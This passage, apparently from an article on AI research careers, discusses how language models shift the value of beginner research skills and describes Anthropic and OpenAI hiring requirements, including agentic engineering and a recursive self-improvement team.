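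Language models help self-taught candidates, who can now ask them questions about a paper at any hour. But they also make beginners' work less scarce, and they have improved a great deal since Nanda commented on them. Being able to run an experiment that somebody else designed is worth less than in 2021, while choosing the experiment and noticing when an exciting result is false are worth more. Nanda expected the deep engineering skill needed to work on a large shared program to be harder to automate than the ability to write a quick experiment. He says personal emails have also lost some of their value, since a model can write an intelligent question about anyone's paper. Doing research that builds on the paper, and linking to it in the email, still takes real effort.

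Job postings have changed less than the work. Anthropic wants its infrastructure engineers to help researchers with "agentic engineering", in which AI agents write and run much of the code. OpenAI is recruiting for a team called RSI, presumably short for recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), and separately for a researcher to work on the safety of such self-improvement. But Anthropic still asks interpretability engineers for at least five to ten years of experience building software, and OpenAI asks researchers for at least two years of research engineering. Neither company has said that skill with AI agents can make up for fewer years of experience.
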